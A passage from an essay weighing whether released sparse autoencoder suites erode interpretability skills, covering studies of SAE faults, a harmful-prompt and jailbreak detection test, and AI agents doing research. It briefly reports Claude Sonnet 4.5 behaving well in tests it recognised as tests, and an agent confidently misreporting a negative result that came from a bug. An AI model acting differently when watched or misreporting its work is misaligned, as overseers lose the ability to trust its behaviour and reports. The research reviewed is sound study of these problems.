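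When every feature was equally common, the gap between designs was far larger. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, and BatchTopK only 3 of the 3,200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's BatchTopK SAEs had recovered every feature once L0 was right, but their data had fewer features than dimensions. The correct L0 therefore doesn't ensure recovery when features outnumber dimensions.

The researchers then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with some of the SAEs' parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

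| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 |

Across the layers and models tested, full training gave significantly better reconstruction than the random versions in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better at identifying concepts in 21 and at editing facts in 20. The paper's claim that the random versions match the trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Training improves the dictionary, but by much less than one would infer from the scores alone.

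A user whose downloaded SAE scored 0.72 for identifying concepts would probably be satisfied. Someone has to train an SAE with random directions to find out that these can score 0.69, which took the researchers about 12 hours on an A100. They did use downloaded SAEs in a small test on CLIP, a vision model, comparing them with completely untrained ones. Some of the downloaded latents were clearer, but many were ambiguous.

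In that early TopK experiment, a researcher relying on a synthetic-data benchmark would have chosen TopK. On real activations it lost that advantage, because TopK SAEs with random parts were again competitive with fully trained ones. Even people who train many variants can misdiagnose them if they test on data that is too simple.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a post about trying to use SAEs for a practical task. Their team had produced Gemma Scope, so they could test the SAEs as users would and retrain them when the SAEs performed badly.

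They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with goals such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something. They chose the task of detecting whether a user's prompt had harmful intent, including when it contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's safeguards. They classified prompts by intent, regardless of whether the model refused them.

For training, they combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. They added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking only how many words a harmful text contained. The final test used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for the text to be repeated in capitals. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had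 1,014 from the same sources, and the final test had 3,850.

The team compared against a linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the final test.

The SAEs did worse. Probes that used the single best latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 latents could fit them and worked well on the validation prompts, but did distinctly worse on the final test. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have had less chance to learn accidental patterns.

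They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the real activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on prompts like those in training and by 0.048 on the final test. The SAEs had evidently lost some information that mattered for recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

The SAEs did help the team find a fault in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team cleaned the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Other researchers had found similar problems without SAEs, but this case shows that a user can find a fault in a dataset with a downloaded SAE even if the SAE itself has faults.

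### What retraining added

Anyone who downloaded Gemma Scope could have done all of this work. They would then have had to decide whether the problem was with the method or only with these particular SAEs.

The team had trained the original chat SAEs on ordinary documents and not on the model's own answers, and suspected that they might have missed features that mainly occur in conversations as a result. Lieberum and colleagues had described the training data in the Gemma Scope paper, so a careful user could have suspected the same thing.

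Smith and colleagues tested the idea by training new SAEs entirely on chat data and by training the existing ones further on it. Both improved detection by similar amounts. They also tried starting from an earlier point in training, resetting some of the latents, and adding the harmful prompts to the data, but none of these clearly changed detection. They recommended fine-tuning an SAE trained on ordinary text on some chat data, because this takes the least compute.

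Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe. The performance lost by using reconstructions on the final test fell from 0.048 to 0.039. A user of the released SAEs might have guessed correctly that they lacked chat data, but she couldn't have known whether adding it would solve nearly all of the problem or hardly any. Fine-tuning showed that the missing data was one cause and that something else was also wrong.

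However, she could have learned this without being able to produce a whole suite. Fine-tuning one SAE was enough, and a user with the right code and chat data could have tried it. She would have needed the confidence to run a short training job and judge the result.

Even Smith and colleagues, who had made the SAEs, couldn't identify the rest of the cause. They considered four explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a perfect SAE would fail too. The SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts badly, or missed some of them. Or the SAEs might represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, so that nothing would lead a probe to favor the meaningful ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true, but its experiments didn't distinguish between them.

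Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the test provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers work better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that a large gap still suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He would have accepted a score slightly worse than the probe's.

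The dispute matters for diagnosis because retraining the SAEs can't resolve it. If Marks is right, no change to their training data, sparsity or design would have closed the gap, and a skilled trainer might have spent months trying.

The team decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs, at least for a while. It said the harmful-intent result alone wouldn't have justified this. Other groups had also reported disappointing results, and Nanda listed faults such as absorption and missing features among his reasons. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but it planned to keep them as one tool among others. It turned to subjects such as comparing models and interpreting models that reason at length.

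Google DeepMind still published Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. A group can therefore keep releasing dictionaries after it has cut back on research into improving them, so a new release doesn't mean that someone is working on every known fault.

The post also shows how hard it is to confirm an improvement. The team used an automated interpretability score to test its penalty on overactive latents. The score showed no clear benefit when averaged equally over all latents. When the team gave more weight to latents that were active more often, the new SAEs tended to score better. The team still wasn't sure the SAEs were better, since the penalty might have split each unclear latent into several equally unclear ones. Noticing that the usual average was misleading didn't require training an SAE, but testing the penalty did.

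### How far users can get with benchmarks and interventions

A critic of the third premise could argue that users don't need to know how a dictionary was trained. They can run benchmarks, change latents and see how this affects the model's behavior. If a dictionary does badly, they can choose another one or use a different method.

There is good evidence that users can find faults in dictionaries they did not train. Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in hundreds of downloaded SAEs, and Ye and colleagues used downloaded SAEs to show that individual neurons did almost as well as the SAEs' features on most tests. Anyone can compare an SAE with a linear probe, as Google DeepMind did. For many projects, knowing that a dictionary doesn't work is enough to make the right decision.

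Interventions do require care, but not necessarily experience of training. Suppose a user wants to see what happens when she changes the latents from **f** to **f′**. If she replaces the model's activation with the SAE's new reconstruction, she also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the model may change for that reason alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, which is to add only the difference to the original activation:

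$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{f})$$

A user can learn this from a paper. Applying it correctly depends more on general experimental skill than on knowing how to choose a learning rate.

Benchmarks are less useful for finding out why a dictionary failed. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of a researcher who looks for a grammatical feature and doesn't find it. She may be looking in the wrong place in the model, or the SAE's design may prevent it from representing the feature. The training text may have contained too few examples, or the encoder may be choosing poor latents from a good dictionary. Any of these could produce the same low score. To tell them apart, someone has to change one factor and keep the others the same, which often means training another SAE.

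Without such comparisons, users can easily blame the wrong factor. Xiao and Wilson found a gap in reconstruction quality between SAEs trained on differently scaled inputs. In one set of experiments, longer training reduced the gap from 0.0198 to 0.0016. A user with only the SAEs from the shorter runs could have attributed the whole gap to the scaling.

But users don't always have to train the variants themselves, because a producer can release them. Chanin and colleagues could show that absorption varies with width and sparsity because Gemma Scope contains SAEs that differ in both. A user could also compute the average similarity between latents at each released sparsity level for one layer, since this needs only the decoder weights. If the average is still falling at the highest L0 in the suite, the sparser SAEs at that layer probably mix features. The user couldn't tell how much higher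 L0 should be without SAEs whose L0 is above the released range.

The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 let a user check whether a latent appears in more than one training run, without training SAEs as Paulo and Belrose had to. She can do this only where extra seeds exist, so she can't check every latent she might care about.

With Gemma Scope 2, a user can do part of the March 2025 experiment without training an SAE. Its chat SAEs are fine-tuned versions of its base-model SAEs, so a user can run both on the same chat activations and see roughly what the extra training changed. Anyone who has the weights of a collection like the one Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench can similarly compare SAEs that differ in design or training time.

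Users can only use released variants to test explanations that the producer anticipated. Those who downloaded Gemma Scope in 2024 could not use it to test the effect of training an SAE on chat answers, because none of its SAEs had been trained on them. A user who thinks of a new explanation for a fault, such as training data that lacked an unusual kind of text, still needs to train an SAE or find someone who will.

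The third premise is therefore wrong about noticing faults, at least when a downloaded dictionary and an independent test are enough to expose them. It is more convincing about identifying causes, although released variants and an understanding of the loss function can help a user partly identify them. Repair usually does require training, but one group can do it for everyone, as long as it is still interested. The main uncertainty is how often people who have never trained an SAE would notice the same faults, since most of those who found them had trained SAEs.

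| Fault | Noticing it | Identifying the cause | Repairing the dictionary | Improving the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absorption | Downloaded SAEs and a probe are enough | The loss function suggests the cause; small training runs confirm it | Needs retraining | Matryoshka loss and token masking reduce it |
| L0 too low | Possible if the suite covers enough sparsity levels | Needs SAEs trained on data with known features | Probably needs a new SAE, since raising L0 later may not work | Choosing L0 automatically is still a goal |
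| Different latents from different seeds | Needs at least two seeds, which Gemma Scope 2 has for some layers | Unclear; several dictionaries may be equally valid | A user can keep only latents that recur, but this doesn't prove they are meaningful | Needs training with many seeds |
| Similar scores on random models | Needs an SAE trained on a random model | Scores may reflect structure that exists without learning | New SAEs may not help if the tests are at fault | Needs tests that separate learned structure from the rest |
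| Good scores despite few correct features | Needs synthetic data or SAEs with random parts | Partly known; common features dominate training | No demonstrated repair on real models | New designs can use the random versions as a minimum to beat |
| Weak detection of harmful intent | Downloaded SAEs and a linear probe are enough | Retraining showed that missing chat data was part of the cause | Fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap | Gemma Scope 2 includes chat answers in training; the remaining cause is unknown |

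## Whether the time saved is worth the skill lost

The fourth premise of the deskilling argument is that the harm from lost expertise outweighs the time that releases save. Some studies relied on released dictionaries that would have taken months to train.

### Studies that the suites made possible

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help people build better probes. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Most of their tests used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope SAEs of three widths, the largest with about a million latents. Probes that used SAE latents had no consistent advantage over probes that used the activations directly.

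Training those three SAEs would have been a large project in itself. The widest has about 7.5 billion weights, so by the rule of thumb behind the earlier cost estimates, training it on 16 billion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The two narrower SAEs and a full run of the language model over the text bring the total to about 1.1 × 10²¹. That much computation would take one A100 around 99 days and cost around $4,700 in rent. But one A100 wouldn't have enough memory, because the widest SAE's weights and the two running averages the optimiser keeps for each weight fill about 90 gigabytes, and an A100 has at most 80.

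Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs in eight designs, which Karvonen and colleagues had already trained for SAEBench. Without downloaded SAEs, they would probably have trained only one or two small ones.

Tools that other people had built around the suites also saved time. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they could eventually find the same problems in datasets with ordinary probes as with SAEs, but that it was considerably easier with SAEs because sites like Neuronpedia already existed.

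A second study needed a dictionary that other people were using. David Chanin, who co-wrote the study of feature absorption, checked SAEBench's tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) by running them five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Because the SAE stayed the same, any difference in its scores had to come from the tests.

Some of the tests were very noisy. One of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), deletes the latents most closely tied to a concept and checks whether this damages the probe for that concept more than the probes for other concepts. At one setting the SAE's average score was 0.094, but two SAEs tested once each would need scores at least 0.083 apart for the difference to be reliable. Training an SAE for this experiment would have added only a few days of computing, but the result would have been less useful to other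 researchers, who want to know how much they can trust scores for the SAEs they already use.

The release saved Chanin one part of the work, but he still had to train SAEs himself, which took know-how, for the rest of the audit, where he needed to watch scores change during training.

Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on finding hidden knowledge in models, and on training safer models. This is the company's own account of its release's success, and it doesn't show how much of this research people would have done anyway. But together with the other two studies, it is strong evidence that the releases saved more than a trivial amount of work.

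### When many groups use the same dictionary

Researchers who study the same dictionary can check and extend each other's results. Other people added the 113 datasets to SAEBench as a test called sae-probes, which Chanin found the most reliable of those he audited. Outsiders who documented absorption in Gemma Scope gave Google DeepMind a reason to change its training method for everyone who would use the next suite. If each researcher had trained a private SAE, a fault in one would have mattered mainly to its owner.

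Researchers who use the same SAE also share its faults. Kantamneni and colleagues found a Gemma Scope latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (guessing scores 0.5). When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. If ten teams used this SAE and each reported that Gemma represents household objects separately in each language, their reports would seem to confirm one another, but all ten could be describing the SAE, whose training text was mostly English, rather than Gemma.

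Training SAEs separately would only partly solve the problem of shared faults. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they studied, including ones of different designs, and people who train their own SAEs often copy their settings from the same few sources. Separately trained SAEs would therefore still share many faults. Researchers who use the same released SAE also share the faults particular to it, such as gaps in its training text or a bug in its producer's code.

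### A break-even example

Some invented numbers show how large a shared fault would have to be. Suppose that 100 projects a year download a dictionary and save four weeks each, which gives a total of 400 researcher-weeks. Suppose also that in some years the dictionary has a fault that delays 60 of the projects by eight weeks, at a cost of 480 researcher-weeks. If the probability of such a fault in any one year is p, releases save more time than they cost when

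$$480\,p < 400, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.83.$$

A fault in a released suite that delayed dozens of projects by two months would have to occur in more than five years out of six for the field to lose time overall. No source seems to report such a fault.

The answer depends on what the 100 teams would have done without the release. Perhaps only half would have trained a dictionary, and the rest would have given up on the idea or used a probe. The release is worth less than four weeks to each of the other 50, because they wouldn't have spent four weeks to get a dictionary. If it is worth two weeks to each on average, the saving is 50 × 4 + 50 × 2 = 300 weeks, and the break-even probability falls to 63%.

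People who train their own dictionaries also make mistakes. If all 100 teams trained one, and one in ten lost eight weeks to a fault, working without releases would take another 80 weeks in total. The release would then save 480 weeks a year. In the worst case, with a shared fault every year, the time lost would equal the time saved. One in ten may be too low for first attempts, since even Bloom had a bug in his GPT-2 SAEs.

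All of these versions compare releases with no releases, but deskilling covers only the losses that occur because users don't know how to train. If experienced trainers would have lost five of the eight weeks to the same fault, missing know-how accounts for only three weeks per project, or 180 weeks in total. To exceed the 400 weeks saved, it would have to account for more than 6.7 of the eight weeks, so experienced trainers would have to find and work around the fault within about nine days. That seems optimistic, since Google DeepMind's team couldn't fully explain why its own SAEs did badly at detecting harmful prompts.

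On time alone, then, the fourth premise looks false. It could still be true because of costs that aren't delays.

### Costs that aren't delays

A fault only delays a project if someone notices it. Otherwise, the project finishes on schedule with a wrong conclusion that other people may build on.

SAEBench illustrates how this can happen with a shared tool. Chanin trained four SAEs of different designs and saved 28 copies of each during training. At one setting, scores fell as training went on, both on TPP and on a test of how well deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier. Taken literally, these scores would mean that training makes an SAE worse. He concluded that researchers should stop using either test to evaluate SAEs.

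Anyone who had relied on those tests to choose between two designs could have picked the worse one without losing any time. Chanin warns that with unreliable measures, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and miss real ones. This harm is hard to measure in weeks because it depends on how good the rejected design was and how long it takes before someone tries it again.

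This case is also evidence that knowing how to train SAEs is valuable, since a user with only finished SAEs couldn't have seen the scores fall during training. But one person with the skill and the time found the problem for everyone who uses SAEBench. To find faults like this, the field needs some people who can train dictionaries, but their share of all researchers matters less.

Improvements that nobody makes are even harder to count. In the invented example, the designs a more skilled field would have produced must be worth 400 researcher-weeks a year to cancel the time saved. That would be a lot for small gains in reconstruction, but a design that made SAEs reliable enough for tasks where they now fail would easily be worth that much. The likelihood of such a design depends partly on whether SAEs can get much better at all, and researchers disagree about that.

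### How quickly the field could regain the skill

Losing a skill does much less damage if people can regain it quickly. With existing libraries and guides, someone could probably train an ordinary SAE within days, and there are still experts to ask. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a new kind of SAE from Anthropic's fellowship programme and describes SAEs as a valuable tool. AI agents that write and run code can also help newcomers.

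In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to raise an SAE's scores on synthetic data with about 16,000 known features and left it running overnight. The main score, F1, measures how accurately latents are active when their features are present. The best SAE from his earlier work had scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 by morning and, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, 0.97 within another day, which matched probes trained with the correct labels.

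One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of. An ordinary SAE selects its latents in one step. Claude's version also calculates the reconstruction error from that first selection and uses it to adjust the selection before decoding. Claude found the paper, adapted the method and tested it without being told to.

Claude was much less reliable at interpreting results. In one round of experiments, a bug kept its code from testing the new idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. It also tended to keep building on the first things that worked.

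It is also unclear whether the improvements hold outside the synthetic data. When Chanin tried the two-step encoder on language models with the setting Claude had chosen, it seemed to break. With a weaker setting, he couldn't tell whether it helped. He estimates that properly testing one design change on a language model can easily cost more than $1,000. A reader pointed out that an agent can try so many ideas that some will score well by luck, and Chanin agreed that this had probably happened in his experiment.

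Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder test, with no score to maximise, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for tabular data can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPUs for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded what it wrote.

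The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Most collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected agents to get stuck on errors.

The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the first hypotheses were reasonable, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on unsuitable data. In one run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had many of the same problems, although it used up its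 budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. Neither question involved training an SAE, but the pattern matches Chanin's experience of an agent that ran experiments well and judged them badly.

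If every experienced trainer left the field, an agent could probably still produce an ordinary SAE from public code. Someone would still have to decide whether it was any good, and neither agents nor people are reliable at that. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, with three random seeds each, and compared them on 34 measures. The variants could be told apart with any confidence on only seven, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the others, the best variant was different for each seed. An expert who had trained SAEs for years would have had the same trouble choosing between them.

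The releases can be blamed for only a limited loss of skill. Running a training job is the easiest part to relearn, and the field still hasn't worked out how to judge a close result. Many kinds of machine-learning work teach the skills of intermediate difficulty, such as suspecting that a negative result came from code that never ran.

Agents may also reduce practice more than releases do. A student who asks an agent to train an SAE learns little more about training than one who downloads an SAE, and she can use an agent even for models that no released suite covers.

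### Whether the skill is worth keeping

If SAEs aren't very useful, it may not matter much who can train them. The most thorough evidence that they aren't comes from Kantamneni and colleagues. They considered a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and uses the one that does best on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to her options would improve her results on new data.

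With plenty of balanced data, she would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average score would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also did not improve the average when examples were scarce, one answer was rare, or some labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected SAEs to help more in these cases. In eight further tests, where the new data differed from the training data in language or wording, ordinary probes usually generalised better.

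Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of SAE probes with ordinary probes shows why the baselines mattered. When the probes read only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probes use latents from every token raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark for steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. A direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, and one built from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

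Drawing on results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that researchers should choose a concrete safety task and use whatever works on it. The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed perfectly behaved in tests that it had recognised as tests. Anthropic compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. This required no dictionary, and it made Claude act less as if it were being tested.

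The team's written version, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and to design new ones only when those fail. Researchers who follow this advice will need an SAE less often, and will need to know how to train one even less often. Nanda still thinks SAEs are very good at suggesting explanations a researcher hadn't thought of. They do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

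Other researchers think the field has given up on SAEs too soon. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Chanin's co-author on *Sparse but Wrong*, calls this an overcorrection in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, although he says SAEs didn't help his own research. He thinks people should try many engineering ideas, such as letting an SAE use earlier tokens to decide which latents to activate, or training it to choose them with reinforcement learning. Researchers can't test these ideas by downloading an existing SAE. On this view, weak results are a reason to keep people who know how to change the method.

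Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI published the scaling laws that many SAE trainers use, defends the older goal of understanding networks completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that such an understanding makes it much easier to work out what a model is doing. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the related point that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful.

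The probing results also don't rule out better SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels still think it reasonable to work on improving them, as long as people don't take this to mean that current SAEs are great. A reader of their post objected, much as Marks did to Google DeepMind's test, that even a perfect SAE might do worse than ordinary probes. Kantamneni and Engels used the same layer for every dataset, and the model may not represent some of the concepts at that layer. An ordinary probe can make up for this by combining many weakly related clues, which a probe limited to a few latents can't do.

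A stronger reason for pessimism is that earlier improvements to SAEs didn't help much. The eight designs that Kantamneni and colleagues compared date from October 2023 to December 2024, when many people were training SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better on the study's 113 datasets, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. If so many skilled trainers made so little progress then, a few more probably wouldn't make a large difference now. But the comparison could have missed small improvements. Chanin found that variants of one design are hard to tell apart even with sae-probes, which uses the same datasets.

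If these doubts are right and SAE research rarely leads anywhere, saving 400 weeks of it matters less, but so does losing the ability to train SAEs. Weak results therefore can't settle whether releases are worth it, though they do make it less important to keep people who can train one more ordinary SAE. The reason to keep people who can change the method is the hope of better SAEs, and the field probably needs dozens of them across several organisations for that, rather than every user.

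### What could preserve the skill

Producers could stop releasing dictionaries, which would address the second premise directly. But researchers would lose all the time that the releases save, and many would switch to probes instead of learning to train their own dictionaries. Less drastic measures can keep most of the benefit of releasing them.

Publishing the training code would weaken the first premise, because people could read it to learn some of what they now learn by trial and error. It would also help with repairs, which are part of the third premise. For Gemma Scope 2, the code would supply the Matryoshka group sizes and penalty weights that the technical paper leaves out, and another group could use the code to fix the suite if Google DeepMind lost interest. Chanin published the code for his audit and the SAEs he trained for it.

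Producers can address the third premise by releasing extra seeds and a wide range of sparsity levels, which let users find faults that don't show up in a single dictionary. Snapshots from different points in training would also help. Chanin's collection has three seeds for each of four variants, with ten snapshots of every run. Each extra seed takes as much compute as the original run, so it makes sense to provide them only for small SAEs at a few layers. These additions help users catch faults but do little to teach them to train SAEs.

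Fine-tuning a released dictionary provides more practice. It gives users a reason to run a training job (the second premise) and a way to repair some faults (the third). Fine-tuning a small SAE for Gemma 2 2B on 10 million tokens would take about eight minutes on an A100, compared with the 50 hours estimated earlier for training it from scratch. A user could try several settings in an afternoon and compare each result with the original.

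Producers could make fine-tuning easier by explaining how they simplified the files. Suppose Google divided the activations by 100 for the first Gemma Scope. The published bandwidth of 0.001 would then correspond to 0.1 on the raw activations that the finished SAEs accept. A user who copied 0.001 into a fine-tuning script would make the band 100 times too narrow, and the thresholds would hardly train. She can estimate the constant from the average size of the raw activations, but only if she knows she needs to. A short script from the producer would prevent the mistake.

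The most direct answer to the second premise is for newcomers to train one small dictionary before they rely on downloaded ones, as some public courses already have students do. Synthetic data would suit this well because students can compare the SAE's latents with the correct features, which they can't do on a language model. Chanin says an SAE on his benchmark takes about 20 minutes to train on one GPU. Students could also break the SAE on purpose, for example by setting L0 too low, and see which of the usual measures reveal the problem.

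In the invented example, if 50 newcomers each spent a week on the exercise, they would use 50 researcher-weeks, an eighth of what the releases save. If the exercise helped the 60 affected projects recover in six weeks instead of eight, it would save 120 weeks in a year with a serious fault. It would then save more time than it takes if such faults occurred in more than 42% of years. The threshold would be lower if people kept using what they had learned for several years. We don't know whether one exercise makes anyone better at noticing faults. A course could test this by giving its students a faulty dictionary to examine, half before the exercise and half after.
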